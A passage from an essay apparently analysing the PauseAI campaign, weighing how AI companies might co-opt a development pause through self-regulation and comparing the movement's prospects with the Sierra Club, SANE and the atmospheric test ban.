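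AI companies could alter a pause to suit themselves. Some people who follow the campaign worry that the companies could set up a body to regulate themselves, get it a say over which research is allowed, and then continue their own work under an exemption for safety research. Newspapers would report that a pause was in force, and the companies would face less competition than before. One PauseAI volunteer describes a meeting of national branches where a proposal for ethical investment guidelines came up. Within minutes, a member who had worked on climate campaigns explained how companies could use the proposal as cover, and gave examples from greenwashing. A group of new recruits would be less likely to include anyone with that experience.

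The historical evidence supports part of PauseAI's claim. The Sierra Club under friendly presidents and SANE after the freeze marches both stayed ready for the next campaign, though neither case proves that a policy would have failed without such an organization.

The test ban lasted even though the movement that had demanded it collapsed within a year. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union never resumed testing in the atmosphere, but they gave up little because they could still test underground. Similarly, AI companies might willingly respect a perplexity cap for years while improving their models in other ways. A pause that held them back would require them to give up more, so it would need more defenders.

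PauseAI would also have to keep its members interested in AI after winning much of what they had asked for. SANE survived the test ban but soon turned most of its attention to Vietnam.
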